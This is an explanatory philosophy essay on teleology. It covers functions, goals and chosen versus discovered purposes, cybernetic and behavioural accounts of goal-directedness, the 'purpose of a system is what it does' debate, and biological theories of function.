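# Chosen and discovered purposes: liking, the choice of ends, and the goals ascribed to systems

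## What it means for something to have a purpose

A purpose is what something is for, or what it is trying to bring about. People ascribe purposes to tools, organs, plants, machines, institutions, single actions and whole lives. Philosophers call the study of purposes teleology, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal, and have disagreed since antiquity about which of these purposes are real. Some may be facts about the thing that would hold even if nobody had thought about it. Others exist because a maker or owner decided on them, or because an observer found it convenient to describe the thing that way. People also seem able to choose what to pursue, though philosophers disagree about how much they can choose.

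In *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of the subject, Matthew Tugby says that functions, goals, aims and purposes all involve a relation of means to end. Explanations that cite them account for a thing's present features by an outcome it tends to produce, as when someone says that a knife is sharp because it is for cutting. An old objection is that such explanations make the future act on the past. Tugby replies that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no later event that could cause its sharpness. A claim about what the knife is for is at least partly a claim about what it can do now.

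### Six examples and four terms

The examples in this section are a kitchen knife, a heart, a thermostat, a marble in a bowl, a chess program, and a twenty-year-old deciding between nursing and boatbuilding. The thermostat is the old kind, with a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends, closes a circuit and starts the boiler; as the room warms, it bends back and the boiler stops. If someone pushes the marble up the side of the bowl, it rolls down, overshoots a few times and comes to rest at the bottom. The chess program compares possible lines of play and returns the move it scores highest.

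A *function* is what a part, trait or tool is for, whether or not it pursues anything itself. A knife's function is to cut, a heart's is to pump blood, and the metal strip's is to gauge temperature, though the strip pursues nothing. Functions differ from mere effects. A heart also makes a thumping noise, which doctors find useful, but thumping is not its function. Functions can also go unfulfilled. A heart that quivers and moves no blood is malfunctioning, but a stone that moves no blood is not, because it has no such function. According to Tugby, one test of any theory of function is whether it preserves these distinctions between function and accident and between malfunction and having no function.

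A *goal* is a state that a system directs its behaviour towards, or that someone describes it as directing its behaviour towards. A thermostat's goal is a room at 20 degrees, and if someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. A chess program's goal is checkmate. The second half of the definition covers cases like a marble in a bowl. The marble returns to the bottom from whichever side it starts, so an observer could call the bottom its goal, although gravity, friction and the curve of the bowl account for everything it does. In the twentieth century, the theory of feedback machines made it pressing to ask whether some feature of the machinery separates the thermostat from the marble.

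Tugby favours a theory on which something performs a function exactly when it contributes to a goal of some system. The strip has a function because it helps to hold the room at 20 degrees. Functions therefore depend on goals, so anyone who accepts the theory and wants the heart's function to be a plain fact must first show that the animal's goals are plain facts too. Rival theories base functions on other things, such as the history of natural selection.

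An *end* is something that an agent pursues, and an *agent* is a system that acts for ends of its own. Many ends are also means. In Aristotle's *Physics*, a man walks in order to be healthy, and drugs and surgical instruments are also for the sake of health. The twenty-year-old may want to work as a nurse for the wage and want the wage for a house. Anything she wants for its own sake and not as a means is a final end. She is an agent if anything is. The marble is not an agent, and whether the thermostat and the chess program are agents is disputed. Scientists can talk of goals without taking a side because, as Tugby notes, a functional explanation does not imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

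Aristotle applied his word for "end" to growing plants as well as to people, but he warned that the last stage of a process is its end only if it is also the best. He mocked a poet for writing that someone had reached the end for which he was born, as if whatever comes last in a life must be what the life was for. By that standard, the marble's coming to rest at the bottom of the bowl is a poor candidate for a purpose.

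### Whose purpose it is, and what settles it

In ordinary talk about a thing's purpose, people confuse two questions. The first is whether the purpose is the thing's own or one that someone else has for it. The second is whether a fact or a choice determines what the purpose is.

Aristotle's contrast between a bed and a living thing is the classic approach to the question of whom a purpose belongs to. Things that exist by nature, he says, have within themselves a source of movement and rest. These include animals and plants, and also earth, fire, air and water. A bed has "no innate impulse to change" as a bed, but it does have one as wood, since the wood would fall or rot whatever shape a carpenter had given it. Aristotle reports a thought experiment by Antiphon, an earlier thinker: if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood gained the power to send up a shoot, wood would come up and not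 a bed. Antiphon took this to show that a thing's real nature is its material, and that the carpenter's arrangement is only an accidental feature. Aristotle accepts the observation but prefers to locate a thing's nature in its form. He argues that a thing is more properly what it is once it has reached its finished state, and that a human being's form is natural by Antiphon's own test, because human beings come from human beings while beds never come from beds.

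The contrast is harder to apply to machines. In Aristotle's example of a doctor who cures himself, the source of the cure is inside the man, but he has it because he is a doctor, and it is only a coincidence that he is also the patient. Aristotle allows that some artefacts may cause changes in themselves in this accidental way. The thermostat does not fit this description well. Unlike a carpenter's bed, it has an internal source of change, and the switching that results is what makes it a thermostat.

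An inner source of change isn't enough for a purpose either, since Aristotle grants one to a lump of earth. André Ariew, in *Platonic and Aristotelian Roots of Teleological Arguments in Cosmology and Biology*, reads him as accepting that many natural events serve no purpose. Rain falls because vapour cools and turns back into water, and if it spoils the grain on someone's threshing floor, that is coincidence. But carnivores with sharp teeth in front and broad ones behind nearly always thrive, and those with other arrangements nearly always die. This is too regular to be coincidence, so the teeth must grow that way for the sake of the animal. On this reading, the marble has no purpose, like the rain, but the heart does, like the teeth. Some scholars think Aristotle gave purposes a larger role.

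Ariew divides Aristotle's cases into two kinds. In the first, the goal is something an agent desires or chooses. A builder builds for the sake of shelter, knows the means and can change them if they fail. In the second, the goal lies in the organism itself. Roots grow downwards for the sake of nourishment, but they aren't aware of this and can't try another way. Plato, as Ariew presents him, treated the second kind as a case of the first. In the *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the cosmos after an external model, and living things are among his artefacts. The heart's purpose would then belong to its maker, as a knife's does. Plato and Aristotle could therefore disagree about whose purpose a heart serves even if they agreed on everything it does.

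Kurt Baier drew a related distinction in "The Meaning of Life", his inaugural lecture at the Australian National University in 1957. In one sense, only people and their actions have purposes, as when a cutler has a purpose in grinding a blade. In the other, things have purposes, as a blade is for cutting. Baier held that a thing has a purpose in the second sense only if someone had a purpose in making it or putting it to use. The two purposes can differ, since the cutler may be working for money while the knife is for cutting onions. Baier thought it degrading to ask what a human being is for, because doing so treats a person as a piece of equipment. He argued that if there is no creator, human beings have no purpose in the second sense but can have as many as they like in the first. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life, meaning of* (1998) lists the lecture as a defence of the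 view that a secular outlook leaves room for meaning in life.

In 1969 the cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished the purpose *of* a system, which is the system's own, from a purpose *for* it, which somebody else has in building or using it. But in ordinary English, "the purpose of a knife" means what Pask would call a purpose for the knife. The terms *own purpose* and *derived purpose* make a similar distinction more clearly. A system has an own purpose because of facts about itself, whatever anyone else intends or says. A thing has a derived purpose because a maker, user or owner gave it that purpose. An *ascribed goal* is one that an observer attributes to a system to explain or predict what it does.

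The other question, about what settles a purpose, separates discovered purposes from chosen ones. Facts settle a *discovered purpose* before anyone decides on it, so everybody can be wrong about it. Tugby recalls a picture of a donkey curling its upper lip, which he took for an accident until he learned that the movement exposes an organ for sensing pheromones. No one had decided that the lip should do this. A *chosen purpose* exists because someone decided on it, but people can be wrong about these too. An archaeologist may take a bone tool for a hairpin and later find that its owner used it to mend nets. She has then discovered a decision that somebody once made. Because people can be wrong about both kinds, telling them apart requires asking what settled the purpose.

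The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. When a gall wasp lays its eggs in an oak, the tree grows a swelling that feeds and shelters the larvae. The swelling is made of oak tissue but serves the wasp, and nobody chose this. Its purpose is not the tree's own, and the facts determine what that purpose is. The answers for the six examples are as follows.

| Example | Purpose | Whose it is | What settles it |
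|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | To cut | The maker's or user's, for the knife | The maker's or user's choice |
| Heart | To pump blood | The animal's own, or a creator's if Plato is right | Facts about the animal, or the creator's choice |
| Thermostat | To hold the room at 20 degrees | The householder's; perhaps also its own | The householder's choice of setting; perhaps also facts about the mechanism |
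| Marble in a bowl | None, unless an observer ascribes one | Nobody's | Nothing beyond the observer's choice of description |
| Chess program | To win | The programmer's; perhaps also its own | The programmer's choice; perhaps also facts about the program |
| Person choosing a career | To nurse, say | Her own | Her choice, on the face of it |

### Three ways to choose a purpose

The word "chosen" hides a further ambiguity, because three different parties can do the choosing.

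A maker or user chooses what a tool is for. They may alter an object to suit the purpose, as when a cutler grinds an edge, or leave it as it is, as when a cook decides to keep a flat stone for crushing garlic. Aristotle noticed that users and makers contribute different knowledge. The helmsman knows what form a helm should have and prescribes it, while the craftsman knows which wood to use and how to work it.

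An observer chooses how to talk and think about a system. They may say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, or that a strip of metal bends and closes a circuit. The thermostat behaves the same way under both descriptions. The choice need not be arbitrary, because some descriptions give better predictions than others.

An agent chooses its own end. A twenty-year-old who decides to become a nurse makes that choice herself, and it changes what she will do for years. If her parents decided for her, the purpose would be theirs, and they would be doing something closer to what a cutler does in deciding what a knife is for. A biographer might later write that she was really escaping the family boatyard, but that purpose would be an observer's choice rather than hers.

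A statement that a purpose is chosen is incomplete unless it identifies who chose it, and for what. A programmer chose that a chess program should play to win, a spectator may choose to describe it as wanting the queen, and the program itself selects one move out of thirty. These choices are easy to confuse, but all three statements can be true even if the program did not choose its end. The program selects means, and whether it could ever choose an end is a separate question.

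### An argument against choosing all the way down

Suppose the twenty-year-old chooses nursing herself. If we ask her why, she says she wants to relieve pain. If we ask why she wants that, she may give another reason, but eventually she will say that it simply appeals to her, and she does not seem to have chosen to find it appealing. The following argument generalises from her case. It is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author.

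1. Either facts about a system settle its purpose, or some agent's choice does.
2. Selecting an end on no ground is picking, and picking gives no purpose.
3. The ground of a choice is, in the end, something that the chooser likes, and nobody chooses what to like.
4. So nobody chooses a purpose all the way down, and a system that likes nothing can choose none.

A defender of Premise 1 must give a reason to think that its two options are the only ones. The use of a coin or a word seems to rest on a shared practice that no single agent decided on, and the defender must place such cases under one option or the other. The same applies to the marble's ascribed goal, unless the defender denies that it is a purpose. The defender must also explain which facts can settle what a thing's purpose is, and theories of feedback and natural selection bear on this question. Finally, the defender must find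 a way to keep the two options distinct, since a choice, once made, is also a fact.

Premise 2 depends on a distinction between *picking*, which is selecting an option with no ground for preferring it, and *choosing*, which is selecting on some ground. Someone who takes one of several identical tins from a shelf is picking. The premise applies this distinction to ends and adds that selecting an end without a ground leaves a person with no purpose. The hard case is someone who tosses a coin between nursing and boatbuilding and then nurses devotedly for forty years. A defender of the premise has to say either that she never had a purpose in nursing or that her purpose came from something after the toss, such as her growing attachment to the work.

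Premise 3 contains two claims. One is that chains of reasons end in liking, meaning a positive response to something when a person has it or imagines it. They could instead end in *wanting*, which is being moved to get something, or *valuing*, which is treating something as worth pursuing or protecting. A person might want or value a thing without liking it. If "liking" is stretched to cover every possible ground, the premise becomes true by definition and uninformative. With a narrower meaning, the premise is partly a claim about psychology and needs evidence. Its defender must then also specify whether liking is a felt experience or any state that plays the same role in guiding behaviour.

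The other claim in premise 3 is that people do not choose what they like. Yet people do cultivate tastes, for example by drinking coffee until they enjoy it or taking up running in the hope of coming to love it. A defender of the premise needs to show that these efforts always start from an earlier liking that the person did not cultivate.

According to the first half of the conclusion, every chosen purpose rests on something unchosen, whether the cutler chooses it for the knife or the nurse chooses it for herself. This follows if the premises hold, but it leaves open whether an unchosen starting point makes the nurse's choice any less her own. The second half concerns systems that like nothing, so applying it to a thermostat or a chess program also requires knowing whether the system likes anything, which may depend on whether liking has to be felt. If the system likes nothing, the argument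 would show only that it doesn't choose its purposes. A heart likes nothing and chooses nothing, but under premise 1 it can still have a purpose if the facts about it settle one.

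## Purpose as goal-directed behaviour

If facts about a system can settle its purpose, the easiest to gather are facts about what it does. Someone who had never seen central heating could watch a thermostat for a week, opening windows and lighting fires, and work out that it keeps the room at 20 degrees, without questioning the householder or taking the cover off. On a behavioural account of purpose, she would then know what the thermostat is for, and she could find out the purpose of an animal or a government department in the same way.

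### Feedback from the goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic statement of this idea and became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

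"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" proposes studying any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. It calls behaviour *active* when the object itself supplies the energy for it, as a running cat does and a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague but holds that the concept of purpose is unavoidable. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose and lets the muscles follow, and the paper regards that purpose as a physiological fact.

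Not every machine is purposeful. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the hands move towards no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* contrasts these with a target-seeking torpedo, which it calls intrinsically purposeful. The torpedo works by negative feedback. It picks up sound from a ship, say, and the gap between its heading and the ship's bearing moves the rudder. As the gap closes, the rudder straightens, and if the ship turns, the gap opens again and the torpedo turns after it. A snake striking at a frog has no time for such corrections, so the paper classes the strike separately, as purposeful behaviour without feedback. But it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. In *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on the history of these ideas, Nahas (2025) traces the apparent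 contradiction to two uses of "feedback", one for a signal from the goal that merely starts a movement and the other for a signal that steers it throughout.

This account avoids the old objection that a goal would have to cause behaviour from the future, since the torpedo's present error moves its rudder. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* also uses the feedback loop to separate goal-directed behaviour from the metaphysical notion of teleology that many scientists reject.

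The account also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects too strongly will swing past it, swing back further, and finally miss it. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. But the example is awkward for a purely behavioural account, because the patient actually spills the water, and doctors know that he means to bring the glass to his mouth because they asked him to.

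### The exchange of 1950 and goals that do not exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that these definitions were too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever things move around it. The definitions also rely on "correlation" but have no definition of it, and in its ordinary sense the word covers any mutual relation between two things. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If a torpedo misses, runs out of fuel and sinks, it ends in a definite spatial relation to the seabed, and nothing in the definition of a goal rules the seabed out. Requiring feedback would rule it out, since no signal from the seabed steers the torpedo, but under these definitions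 some behaviour without feedback is also purposeful.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver. It makes no difference to the man, who should jump the same way in either case. But the example leaves open whose purpose the car serves. If an engineer built the controls to kill him, the car may serve the engineer's purpose.

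The philosopher Hans Jonas, as Nahas recounts, made a similar point about pilots. A pilot keeps a vessel on course for some further end, which may be his own or his commander's. An automatic device can take over the steering, but a description of its inputs and outputs leaves out why anyone wanted the vessel to stay on course.

According to Nahas, the reply to Taylor also allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, with the movement of a compass as one example. This concession weakens the reply, because if a needle that settles on north is purposeful, it is hard to see why a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl is not.

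Another difficulty is that some goals do not exist. European explorers crossed South America looking for El Dorado, a city of gold. Their behaviour was purposeful, but they could not reach a correlation with a city that did not exist, or receive signals from it. The thermostat raises a milder form of the same difficulty. When the room is at 17 degrees, the 20-degree room that is its goal does not yet exist and cannot send signals, so the strip responds only to the current air temperature.

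Control engineers avoid the difficulty by locating the goal inside the system. A control system has a *set point*, a stored value that it compares with what it senses, and it acts on the difference. Turning the dial on the old thermostat changes its set point, the temperature at which the strip closes the circuit. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. If so, an explorer looking for a golden city would be trying to make what he sees match a stored image of the city, and he could act on that image even if the city did not exist.

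This solves the problem, but it requires looking inside the system, since a set point is part of the machinery. It also raises the question of where the set point came from. In a thermostat, a householder chooses it. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine whom Nahas discusses alongside Jonas, thought that living things differ from such machines because they can create new set points in response to challenges from their environment.

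### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, also identified goal-directedness by behaviour but did not require a separate object. His "Teleology Revisited" (1977) uses two marks of goal-directedness, which Bedau explains and then criticises in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is *plastic* towards a goal state if the system can reach it by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, the system adjusts its behaviour when something inside or outside it threatens to prevent the goal state.

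Nagel's example is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. In the simplified version that philosophers use, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks, the proportion of water rises, and the kidneys and muscles adjust their rates enough to bring it back down. If the animal sweats, they adjust in the opposite direction. The behaviour is plastic because the system can correct proportions that are too high or too low, and can vary the strength of the correction. It is persistent because a disturbance in either direction sets off a correction. An observer could establish all this with blood tests, without assuming anything about what kidneys are for.

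The marble in the bowl passes the same tests, since it returns to the bottom from any side, and a pendulum in gusty wind does much the same. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Almost any process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks that all such processes have goals. Nagel himself admitted that if they did, the concept would be superfluous because it would mark no difference. Mathematicians can construct a goal that any given behaviour serves perfectly, so finding a goal that fits is too easy to count as a discovery.

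One response is to say that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if someone takes an interest in the state it maintains. Bedau has three objections. First, it would mean that goal-directed systems could not exist without human beings. Second, people take no interest in most of the goals that such systems have, and there are surely forms of life, with goals of their own, that nobody will ever discover. Third, interest isn't enough, since someone can care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving it a goal. A defender could meet the first two objections by counting the interest that somebody would take if they came across the system. But that strengthens the third objection, because a person could take an interest in anything.

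### More complicated pendulums

Nagel preferred to add a condition that would exclude marbles and pendulums as too simple. He required the variables governing the behaviour to be independent, so that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau tries several ways of making this precise and tests each on equilibrium systems and on systems that do have goals.

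If a goal-directed system must have at least two independent variables, an idealised pendulum doesn't qualify, but one whose bob hangs from a rubber band does. The band's length varies with the local temperature, which can't be calculated from the strength of gravity. A pendulum hung from a balloon also qualifies, because air pressure controls the balloon's height and gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Most real pendulums would qualify, because factors such as air resistance also affect them.

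The rubber and balloon pendulums each have only one restoring force, so a defender could require two independent ones. The blood system has two, in the kidneys and the muscles. But so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it, and adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. The defender could also require the two forces to be coordinated, which gravity and magnetism are not. That would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond directly only to the water in the blood and are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

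Another approach is to require that the disturbing forces be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes the pendulum, whose restoring forces balance the disturbing ones, but it also excludes the blood system when it is working properly, since that system matches each disturbance with an equal correction. Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and reduce its steam supply as they rise. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the machine's construction tied the two together. Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depended on how its system was built, because nothing pushes the marble back once the sides of the bowl are gone.

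The remaining suggestion is to require that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber. These connections are very indirect, but the apparatus still has no goal.

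These cases rely on the intuition that no pendulum has a goal, so someone willing to grant pendulums very modest goals can resist them. They also leave room for an account based on mechanism. The thermostat, unlike the marble, compares the room's temperature with a set point and uses the difference to control a separate supply of energy. Feedback without a set point doesn't seem to be enough for a goal. A lake with no outlet rises in a wet year, spreads over more ground, loses more water to evaporation and falls again, but it isn't aiming at its usual level. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on internal structure face analogous problems, though none of his pendulums has a set point. He himself holds that equilibrium systems lack goals when their behaviour is of no value for anything.

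### What institutions do

Stafford Beer, a British management cybernetician, applied a behavioural account to organisations. In an address at the University of Valladolid in October 2001, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he said that "the purpose of a system is what it does". The essay *POSIWID*, named after the maxim's acronym, quotes the passage. Beer called the maxim a bald fact and a better starting point for understanding than attributions of good intention or moral judgement. Elsewhere he added that there is no point in claiming a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

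Beer's wording suggests that he meant goals an observer ascribes to a system. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer will "impute" a system's purpose from its actions and the state that results. This gives an outsider a working hypothesis that does not depend on what the managers say. One admirer of the maxim explained that consultants like Beer constantly met clients who defended a failing arrangement by restating what it was supposed to do. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, puts the idea more strongly and recommends starting by assuming that a system's outputs are precisely the ones its design was meant to produce, so that "the machine is never broken".

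In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim with counterexamples. The purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure as many patients as it can, even if it cures only two-thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. The purpose of New York's buses is to carry people, and the four billion pounds of carbon dioxide they emit are a side effect. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander imagined a government department dedicated to emitting carbon dioxide through a vast network of pipes, along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. The department and the bus system both emit gas and move people around, and Alexander argued that it is useful to be able to say which of these each one is for.

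One commenter replied that the hospital's design, given its budget, staff and available drugs, is a design for curing 66 per cent of patients. Alexander answered that if someone offered the hospital a cheap and easy way to raise its cure rate, it would eventually adopt it. He also predicted that if the rate were on track to reach 70 per cent and someone proposed getting a doctor to relapse into alcoholism to bring it back down to 66, the hospital would fire them. The hypothesis that the hospital aims to cure as many patients as possible, rather than 66 per cent of them, therefore predicts its behaviour.

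This test still relies on behaviour, but it includes what the hospital would do if conditions changed, much as Nagel's persistence does. It works well against the maxim, because the hospital would not resist an improvement in its cure rate, and the bus company would not burn extra fuel if cleaner engines reduced its emissions. But the test still faces the equilibrium problem. Suppose a donor pays for extra staff, the cure rate rises to 70 per cent, and it falls back to 66 after the money runs out. Nobody is aiming at 66 per cent, but the rate returns to it after the disturbance, as a marble does, because the budget and the disease hold it there.

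In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Reddy defends the maxim as a rule of thumb for certain cases. He distinguishes bad results caused by hard constraints, such as the difficulty of curing cancer, from those caused by an organisation's incentives. For example, a civil service may say it drives rapid change while its rules encourage caution and slowness. Because it could change those rules, Reddy thinks its behaviour is a better guide to its purpose than its self-description.

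Alexander treats "purpose" and "goal" as synonyms and would say that the civil service has the goal of rapid change and fails at it. Reddy answers that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often want conflicting things, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who equates its purpose with somebody's intention, because it isn't clear whose intention should count. But Reddy's own test depends on whether a different structure would have produced different results, and he accepts that in cases like the hospital someone has to analyse the structure directly. Behaviour must then be evidence about an institution's purpose rather than the purpose itself.

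*The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025) suggests identifying a system's purpose by its incentives. Its pseudonymous writer worked at Meta and says the company judged employees on whether people spent more time looking at screens and clicking on advertisements, not on its declared mission of connecting people. Google Search, by contrast, mainly rewarded staff for making search useful. By this standard, many side effects are not purposes. If no police department rewards officers for shooting innocent people, such shootings are not a police department's purpose, even if they keep happening.

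Rewards can also be badly designed. A reader of the post pointed out that political parties seek donations to win power, and seek power to change things. Someone looking only at the rewards for fundraising would mistake donations for the purpose. robotelvis replied that such rewards are reasonable if the organisation also rewards the higher goal or watches for damage to it, and that otherwise it cannot claim the higher goal as its purpose. That seems too strict. The post describes a hospital that judges a doctor on whether patients feel cared for, whether they get diagnoses and how much the hospital can bill insurers, and concludes that improving health is not that hospital's purpose. But a hospital that was trying to improve health but appraised its doctors poorly would look the same. The proposal also does not cover cars, which nobody rewards.

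Another reader suggested that a system's purpose is whatever it does that helps it continue to exist. On this view, carrying passengers is part of a bus system's purpose because it helps keep the buses running the next year, whereas emitting carbon dioxide is not. The idea resembles theories that base biological functions on natural selection. In reply, robotelvis called it fascinating but warned that it is easy to invent a story about how almost any harmful practice keeps an organisation going.

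### Failure and side effects

Even a test that includes behaviour under changed conditions can fail to distinguish a purpose from a side effect that always accompanies it. When a heart beats too weakly, the body drives it harder, which restores both the blood flow and the thumping, so the two effects are equally persistent. To tell them apart, an observer would need a case where one occurs without the other, such as a patient with a nearly silent mechanical pump, whose body would do nothing to restore the noise.

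Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's commenters, proposed a similar test for institutions, based on the Catholic principle of double effect. She asked whether the system would switch to producing the good result without the bad one if it could, as the cancer hospital would. Alexander found the test interesting but doubted that it always has an answer. A charity's board, donors and junior staff might gladly stop paying its chief executive while the chief executive refused to work unpaid, leaving it unclear what "the charity" would do.

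Failure is harder to deal with, because a system can fail in a stable way. Bedau notes that a defective goal-directed system may be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state, so a behavioural test would assign it the wrong goal. A thermostat with a bent strip may hold the room at 14 degrees despite open windows and lit fires. An observer would conclude that its purpose is to keep the room at 14, and she would be right about what it does. To find out that it is faulty, she has to look at the dial, which the householder set to 20. A diseased kidney that steadily keeps too much water in the blood has no dial, so if 90 per cent is still the right level for that animal, something other than its present behaviour must make it right.

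## Natural function and what is good for an organism

When a vet says that a dog's kidney is faulty because it keeps too much water in the blood, she seems to be reporting a fact. Philosophers of biology have three main theories of what that fact could be. One is based on the history of kidneys, another on the part a kidney plays in something the animal can do, and the third on what the rest of the body needs from the kidney now. If functions depend on one of these kinds of fact, people can discover functions that nobody chose.

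### Selected effects

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that was meant to cover organs and artefacts alike. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, set it out in two clauses. To say that the function of X is Z means that:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Windscreen wipers, an example from *Function and Teleology*, fit this definition easily. The manufacturer put them on the car because they clear water, and they clear water because they are on the car. Hearts are harder to fit. A heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping can't explain why it is there. Allen and colleagues therefore think the definition has to refer to earlier hearts of the same type. Earlier animals survived and bred because their hearts pumped blood, which is why their descendants have hearts.

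Wright's definition does not mention natural selection. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander made selection central in their *selected-effects* account, which defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of the trait. *Rethinking Biological Functions* uses the heart to show how the account separates functions from side effects. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and sent pressure waves through the body, but it was the pumping that kept the animals alive, so only the pumping is a function.

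The account also explains how a kidney can be faulty. A diseased kidney still belongs to a line of kidneys that natural selection favoured for keeping the blood at about 90 per cent water, even when it fails to do so itself.

However, William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood, more than two hundred years before Darwin published his theory. If Harvey knew the heart's function, it is not obvious why an analysis of his claim should mention evolution. A defender can reply that people knew what water was before anyone knew its chemical composition, and that selection is what functions turned out to be. This is reasonable, but it makes the evolutionary account a theory about functions rather than an analysis of what people mean by the word. Critics also complain that, on this account, nothing a heart does today affects its function. A heart that has pumped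 for seventy years and one that never beat have the same function because they have the same kind of ancestors.

### Causal roles

Robert Cummins, another American philosopher, used functions to explain how an animal with a heart does the things it does, whereas Wright had used them to explain why animals have hearts. On Cummins's *causal-role* account, a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the system that contains it, and its functions are whichever of its effects help explain that capacity. A pigeon's wings have the function of generating lift relative to its capacity to fly, and the heart has the function of pumping blood relative to the body's capacity to get oxygen to its tissues.

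This account does not depend on a trait's history, so it suits anatomists who study fossils. They can seldom find out what natural selection favoured in an extinct animal, but they can use engineering principles to work out what a bone of a certain shape could do.

The diseased kidney is harder to explain on Cummins's account. Allen and colleagues point out that, on this account, anything with a function must be able to perform it now. A heart that can no longer pump would then have lost its function rather than failed at it, so malfunctioning would be the same as having no function. A defender could compare the heart with healthy hearts of the same kind, but would then need to explain why the healthy ones set the standard.

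The account also allows too many functions. Doctors use the heart's thumping to detect disease, so thumping is a function of the heart relative to the body's capacity to reveal disease to a doctor. Which parts contribute to a specified capacity, and how, is a matter of fact. But an observer can specify any capacity, so the account does not give the heart a single purpose independent of anyone's interests.

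### Kant and self-maintenance

The third account comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant called a living thing a *natural purpose*, meaning that its parts exist by means of and for the sake of one another. A tree produces leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not make it, and a broken watch does not mend itself. As Nahas explains, Kant thought that organisms and artefacts both show an order people associate with design, but organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce.

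Kant held that human beings cannot make sense of an organism without thinking of its parts as if they were there for a reason. He took this principle only as a guide to judgement and did not conclude that purposes are part of nature. On this view, an anatomist who finds an unfamiliar gland should ask what it is for, because the question leads to discoveries, but the answer does not describe a purpose in the gland. Kant also denied that anyone would ever explain a blade of grass as Newton had explained the motions of the planets, though the biologist Ernst Haeckel later said that Darwin had done so. Kant's natural purposes are therefore similar to goals that an observer ascribes, except that he thought the observer had no real alternative to ascribing them.

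Modern defenders of the *organisational* account often cite Kant's phrase "organised and self-organising being", as *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes, but they drop his restriction and treat self-organisation as a fact about organisms. For Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, a trait has a function in a system if it meets three conditions:

- the trait helps to maintain the system's organisation;
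- that organisation produces and maintains the trait;
- the system is *differentiated*, which means that it produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood to the lungs, the liver and the rest of the body, which supply the oxygen and nutrients that keep the heart muscle alive. Its thumping does nothing to keep this loop going, so it is not a function. The third condition excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns but has no separate organs. A hurricane is harder to exclude because its eye and rain bands could count as organs.

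Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, say that the rest of the body *presupposes* the heart's pumping, because the other organs cannot maintain themselves without it. They think this dependence also determines how fast the heart should pump at any moment, just as a person who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. On this view, the diseased kidney is faulty because the dog's other organs need it to remove more water.

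But suppose the dog lives for years in this condition, resting more than it used to. One might say that its body has adjusted and now presupposes the new level. Nahas reports that Georges Canguilhem regarded illness as a new norm of life, but one that tolerates less change in the environment. On this view, the dog could have adjusted and still be ill, since it may manage well on a cool day and collapse on a hot one. This makes health a matter of degree, which seems true of kidney health in any case.

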